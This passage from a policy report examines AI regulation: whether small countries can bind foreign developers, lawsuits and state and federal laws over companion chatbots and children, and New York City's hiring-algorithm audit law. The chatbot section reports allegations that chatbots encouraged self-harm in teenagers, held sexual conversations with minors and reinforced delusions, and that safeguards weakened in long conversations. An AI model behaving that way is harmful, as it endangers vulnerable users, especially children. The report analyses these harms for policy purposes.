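The tests also depend on evidence that existing measures are failing, but developers can keep that evidence private. A government could correct this by exempting disclosure duties from its test, or by requiring much less proof for them.

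### Whether a small country can regulate foreign developers

Both governments also had to consider that most of the companies they might regulate are based elsewhere. In 2024, DSIT raised the possible need for rules that reach beyond Britain's borders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. In a copyright case that Breese describes, Getty Images sued Stability AI in England, partly for copying Getty's pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

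A country has more power over what companies sell to its residents. According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether a developer accepts those terms depends largely on the size of the market. If a developer earned £100 million a year in profit from British customers and a British law cost it £10 million a year to follow, it would stay. In a country a twentieth of the size, it would earn £5 million. A similar law would still cost it about £10 million, because a safety test costs about the same wherever a government requires it, so the developer would leave. If the smaller country accepted the reports that the developer already files in Brussels and California, the cost might fall to £1 million, and the developer would stay in both countries.

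This is a good reason for small countries to copy the duties of larger ones. It also helps that companies sometimes apply one country's rule everywhere, as Anthropic did with the text watermark it added for the EU. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a developer might quit a small market at a loss to discourage larger ones from passing the same law. It also leaves out early access for a public institute, which a developer can withdraw much more easily than a product with paying customers because it earns little or nothing directly.

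Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. The committee points out that Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and that they are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. Their developers may have no British sales to lose. Britain can still put duties on British organisations that use these models, and the October clause seems to rely on a similar connection, reaching developers through the essential services they supply. Such duties could keep a dangerous model out of a power station, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

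Reynolds's argument is strongest on slowing AI development. A British law could not make an American or Chinese laboratory pause its training, and one that bound only developers in Britain would mostly move the work abroad. The committee agrees that domestic law is not enough. It says five approaches may all be necessary: a convention on AI safety, targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, and criminal penalties for misuse. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure such a convention. Negotiating one is likely to take years, but reporting duties and whistleblower protection do not depend on it.

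## Companion chatbots and children

Australia's Productivity Commission expected existing law to cover most harms from AI. American lawsuits over companion chatbots test that expectation under conditions that favour it. A companion chatbot is a program that talks with its user as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character would. Families who sue over one know which product their child used and often have the conversations in writing, and the largest companies can afford to pay damages. By Shavell's theory, liability should therefore work much better for companion chatbots than for phone calls that use a cloned voice.

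### Use and harm

A July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion chatbot and more than half used them regularly (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Younger children use general-purpose chatbots too. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in that state, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the number.

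Plaintiffs allege that chatbots have encouraged self-harm, held sexual conversations with minors and reinforced delusions. Two deaths have shaped the debate. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, and Adam Raine in April 2025, aged 16, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies.

Researchers do not know how often chatbots cause such harm. If companions had no effect on suicide, about 72% of the teenagers who died by suicide would still have tried one, because 72% of all teenagers have. A list of cases therefore cannot show whether the risk has risen, or by how much. Surveys that link heavy use to loneliness have a similar weakness, since lonely teenagers may use chatbots more.

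Experiments have not settled whether companion chatbots harm children. In a 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The study also included no children.

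### The case against Character.AI

Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The founders had built chatbots at Google and later returned there under a $2.7 billion deal.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. Conway was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the words were speech.

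The other dispute was whether a chatbot is a product. Strict liability applies to defective products, but courts do not normally treat words and ideas as products. Conway allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas it expressed.

The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls that division illusory because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. Goldman also points to an Illinois court that had rejected, partly on free-speech grounds, claims that the game platform Roblox addicted its users. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

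In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. The court filings contain no admission of liability. Conway's court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fifteen months of litigation had produced one preliminary ruling, which no higher court reviewed and which binds no other court.

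### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that the company was blaming everyone else, including Adam, for using ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

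Causation is the hardest part of any such case. Suppose that 100 teenagers in a large group would die by suicide without chatbots, and that chatbots raise the number to 150. A civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Chatbots caused only a third of these deaths, so families with no evidence beyond these figures would all lose, and the companies would pay nothing for the 50 deaths they caused. If the number rose to 250 instead, chatbots would have caused 60% of the deaths, so every family would win, and the companies would pay for 100 deaths they had not caused. Saved conversations help because a jury can read what the chatbot wrote to the person who died, but the jury must still guess what would have happened without it.

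The courts have also moved slowly. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI denies, and whether the First Amendment or Section 230 protects the company.

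By early September 2026 the number of cases had grown to more than 30, most over ChatGPT and some over the deaths of adults, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company advertised a harmful product as safe, particularly to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims at the same time and may reach different answers.

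### What the companies changed, and when

Both companies changed their products long before any court had ordered them to.

| Date | Pressure | Company response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces crisis messages and new protections for minors |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes plans for better safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry; Garcia and Adam's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls and alerts to parents of teenagers in distress |
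| October 2025 | California passes SB 243; senators introduce the GUARD Act | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, from 25 November |

The first two rows are good evidence that lawsuits matter, although OpenAI had probably begun its plans before the Raines filed. The last row is harder to interpret. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* credits the bill for Character.AI's decision, but senators had introduced it only a day before the announcement, which is too little time to plan such a change. By then Character.AI also faced several lawsuits, an adverse ruling, a federal inquiry and a new state law, and nobody outside the company can tell which counted most. The companies could reverse any change that no law requires.

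### State laws

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Companies must begin reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027.

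Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum gives people with small losses a reason to sue. Families also no longer have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a defective product, because the statute sets out the company's duties to them. They must still prove that the violation caused the injury.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Idaho, Oregon and Washington have since restricted companion chatbots for minors, according to Algeria Tech News. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026.

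### The GUARD Act and the House package

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require companies to verify users' ages. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). All chatbots would have to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and states could still pass their own protections.

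The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The full Senate had not yet voted on it in late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique by a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

The House took a milder approach. On 29 June it passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). It includes the SAFE Bots Act. As Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) described it in March, the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and suggest a break after three hours, and would bar them from posing as doctors or therapists. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own.

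The package might also make it harder to sue social media companies over how they design their products. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that critics object to a clause that would do this by overriding state law. Senator Maria Cantwell said the clause would have prevented landmark cases in California. A similar clause for chatbots could remove the legal pressure that has led companies to act so far, leaving children little protection beyond a reminder to take a break.

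### Whether safeguards work

Most of these laws rely on referrals to crisis services, but there is little evidence that referrals are enough. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam Raine received more than 100 of them. A referral may do little if the conversation then continues as before.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, which limits what simple tests can prove. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but they handled those in the middle range inconsistently. Companies have since replaced those models, and asking single questions is very different from a teenager talking to a companion for months.

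Age limits depend on being able to identify which users are children. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. It would block 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and let 10,000 minors through. The blocked adults would then have to prove their age or lose access.

Users usually have to prove their age with a face scan or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to review age appeals. The digital-rights group EFF accepts that a narrower version of the GUARD Act addresses some of its earlier objections, but still opposes the age checks as a threat to privacy and online speech.

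A ban also removes any benefits the chatbots offer. ITIF argues that companions can be tutors, coaches or therapists for minors, and that the GUARD Act stops parents from deciding whether their children use them. When Character.AI announced its own limits, even lawyers for the families worried about cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent on its chatbots.

The constitutional objection to age checks has weakened since Goldman wrote that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify age. That ruling concerned sexual material, which states may keep from minors, so a law requiring age checks for ordinary conversation could still be challenged.

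### Would the courts have been enough?

This record makes a good case for relying on liability. OpenAI responded to the Raines within a day, and Character.AI closed its main feature to minors before any federal law required it. Attorneys general needed no new statute to sue. Courts can award damages for whatever design flaw turns out to matter, while a legislature has to guess in advance, and a three-hour reminder may prove to be a poor guess. Weil's argument that developers should pay for the harm they cause fits chatbots better than it fits most AI risks.

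But lawsuits came only after children had died, and two years of litigation have not settled what legal duties chatbot companies have to children. A settlement with secret terms gives other companies little guidance on designing a safer product. Makers of small companion apps may be too obscure to attract a lawsuit and unable to pay a judgment, so the threat of lawsuits puts much less pressure on them than on OpenAI. Garcia and Adam's mother, Maria Raine, were among more than 400 parents who urged the Senate committee to act, even though both were among the few people with a strong case in court.

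Of the seven questions, the one about the legal gap gave the strongest reason for a statute. Existing law covered the harm in principle, but families could not know whether courts would treat a chatbot as a product or its output as protected speech. The harm was also too severe for it to be reasonable to wait years for courts to decide. Both reasons support a law like SB 243, which defines a company's duties and lets injured people enforce them, even though researchers have not measured how much harm chatbots cause overall.

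They offer weaker support for banning companions, because a ban needs a workable definition and an age check that people will accept. Technology companies are trying to shape the definitions, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they want state rules to exempt some of their key products. Even a careful definition may miss the danger. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, a general assistant that a ban on chatbots designed as companions might not have covered.

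## Audits of hiring algorithms: a law without a voluntary stage

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and to publish the results. The law's definition of the software it covers is awkward. The City Council passed it in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4, according to Fortune (2021), without first trying company pledges or an industry code. No government had required such audits of commercial software before. After two postponements, the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, but few employers have published an audit.

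### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that condition narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The software meets it only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

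The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the employer does not have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

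The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. American regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 40 women. A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications, and a tool with a high ratio may still discriminate.

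Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking federal law.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and these combined groups can be very small. In one of the department's own examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as these 17 women. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, but applicants would have to work out the ratio themselves.

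For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the rate that men do.

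### The student survey and the state audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

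The study found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), with 11 employers publishing both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the employers used software the law covers. If a tenth of the 267 did, 14 reports would mean that about half complied, but if 60% did, only about 9% complied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

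The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential violations. The comparison shows how carefully the city checked these companies, but because all 32 had published audits, it can't show how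 many employers ignored the law altogether.

The department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). This is partly because the city's telephone hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. But even if it misdirected genuine callers just as often, two complaints would suggest only about eight attempts in two years, so most rejected applicants evidently never tried to complain.

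*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's reply. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this proves little because it had barely looked for violations. It also said it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

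### Why so few audits appeared

The definition lets employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives an interview and work experience 30% each. An employer that uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each needs no audit. An applicant could not tell the two employers apart, and an inspector would have to find out how each one really makes its decisions. When Wright's team wrote to the employers in its sample, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some surely used no such software, but outsiders could not check.

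The city also relies on complaints from rejected applicants, who seldom know enough to file one. They usually learn about the software from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not send one. The city keeps no register of covered employers or central collection of their audits, so inspectors must first find out which employers use the software.

Publishing a poor audit result can also cost an employer more than hiding it. At one violation a day, the maximum fine for a year is $547,500. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying that, hiding the audit costs it about $5,500 on average. If publishing would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by one percentage point, publishing costs $10,000 on average, so the employer saves money by breaking the law. If better enforcement raised the chance of the maximum fine to 5%, hiding the audit would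 cost about $27,000, and publishing would be cheaper.

The published accounts disagree about whether the department needs new powers to investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no such power. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the Comptroller concluded the department may already do so but rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, the city could repair much of its enforcement without new legislation.

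### The city's next steps

Since then, the city has mostly added institutions rather than changed the rule. A bill that the New York City Council (2025) described in November 2025 would set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, but only for tools that city agencies use. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI, run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. That would help people who suspect a violation, but not those who never learn that software assessed them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

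The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC and now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, which he set out in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine's other priorities include pricing and subscriptions, so the department will have to divide its attention between these and hiring software.

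### Colorado's attempt at a broader law

Colorado avoided some of New York's mistakes, but its law never took effect. The legislature passed it in 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Unlike Local Law 144, it required the companies that develop AI systems, as well as those that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

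The law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. In April xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The changes were hard to follow, and more than three weeks after the repeal, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old start date.

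PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting the focus from the technology to its real-world results. That could make the law easier to apply, because rejected applicants know the result of a decision but not how the software works. The law's future is also uncertain. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, while enforcement remained suspended because of xAI's lawsuit.

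No company ever had to meet the broad duties in Colorado's law, so Colorado provides no evidence on whether such duties reduce discrimination. The law does show that broad duties carry a political risk, because they were demanding enough to make companies fight them. New York's narrow rule survived partly because employers could easily avoid it.

### What discrimination law already reached

Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before either law. Federal law forbids deliberate discrimination and, in many cases, selection methods that put one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants.

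A harder case is under way against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many other companies. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, which the judge called an "odd" claim for a company based in California, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

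Mobley's case is broader than Local Law 144 because it is against the vendor, which the New York law does not regulate, and includes age and disability, which the New York audits do not cover. But three years after Mobley sued, the court was still deciding which claims could go ahead. Federal agencies are also less likely to bring such cases, since President Trump told them in April 2025 to give low priority to claims based only on unequal results.

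The legal gap was therefore mainly a lack of evidence. Applicants see only their own rejection, and proving a pattern takes data on thousands of applicants, which the employer or vendor holds. Published audits could have supplied some of that evidence, but employers with poor results had good reason not to publish them.

### The case for repairing the law

Local Law 144 has nevertheless made auditing a working practice. Wright's team had found 19 audit reports a month after enforcement began, and Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 by early November 2024. The second search may simply have been more thorough, but researchers now have real audits to study and criticise. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to run the required tests, and the problems they met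 with data and measurement. Their firm benefits from such laws, but knowing about these problems would be useful to any government drafting one.

Wright and colleagues also think the law made some employers consider whether they needed the tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. It is unknown whether this reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

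The table sets out repairs that follow from their criticisms, with the main drawback of each.

| Weakness | Repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | Cover any software that scores or ranks applicants | Some minor tools would need audits |
| Nobody has a list of audits | Require employers to file them on one public site, in one format | The city must run the site and check it |
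| Publishing a bad ratio invites a lawsuit | Protect employers for a short time while they fix the tool | Rejected applicants may lose compensation |
| No ratio is too low | Set a minimum | Small groups can fall below it by chance |
| Audits ignore human recruiters | Publish the same ratios for human decisions | Some employers lack the data |

Better audits would also need clearer instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool.

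### Who has to obey

Local Law 144 failed on scope, even though its formula is exact and its deadlines are clear. Anyone can calculate 0.30 ÷ 0.50, but only the employer knows whether a score counted for more than an interview. The question about a workable rule, one of the seven, therefore has to cover who must obey as well as what they must do. Rules on marking AI images are easier to enforce because an inspector can generate an image and look for the mark. Illinois's planned audits of frontier developers also have an advantage, since only a few companies are large enough to be covered.

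A voluntary stage would probably not have produced many more audits, because employers with poor ratios would have had the same reason to stay silent. A short trial with a few dozen employers might still have helped. Before making the rule final, the city could have asked each employer whether the draft definition covered its software, then looked at how the employer made decisions, to see how easily employers could avoid the rule. The city did hold two rounds of public comment, but comments mainly show what interested parties want rather than how they would respond to the rule.

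The city also did not act quickly on the first evidence. The students finished their searches four months after enforcement began, and more than two years later, in January 2026, DLA Piper was still explaining the same definition to employers.
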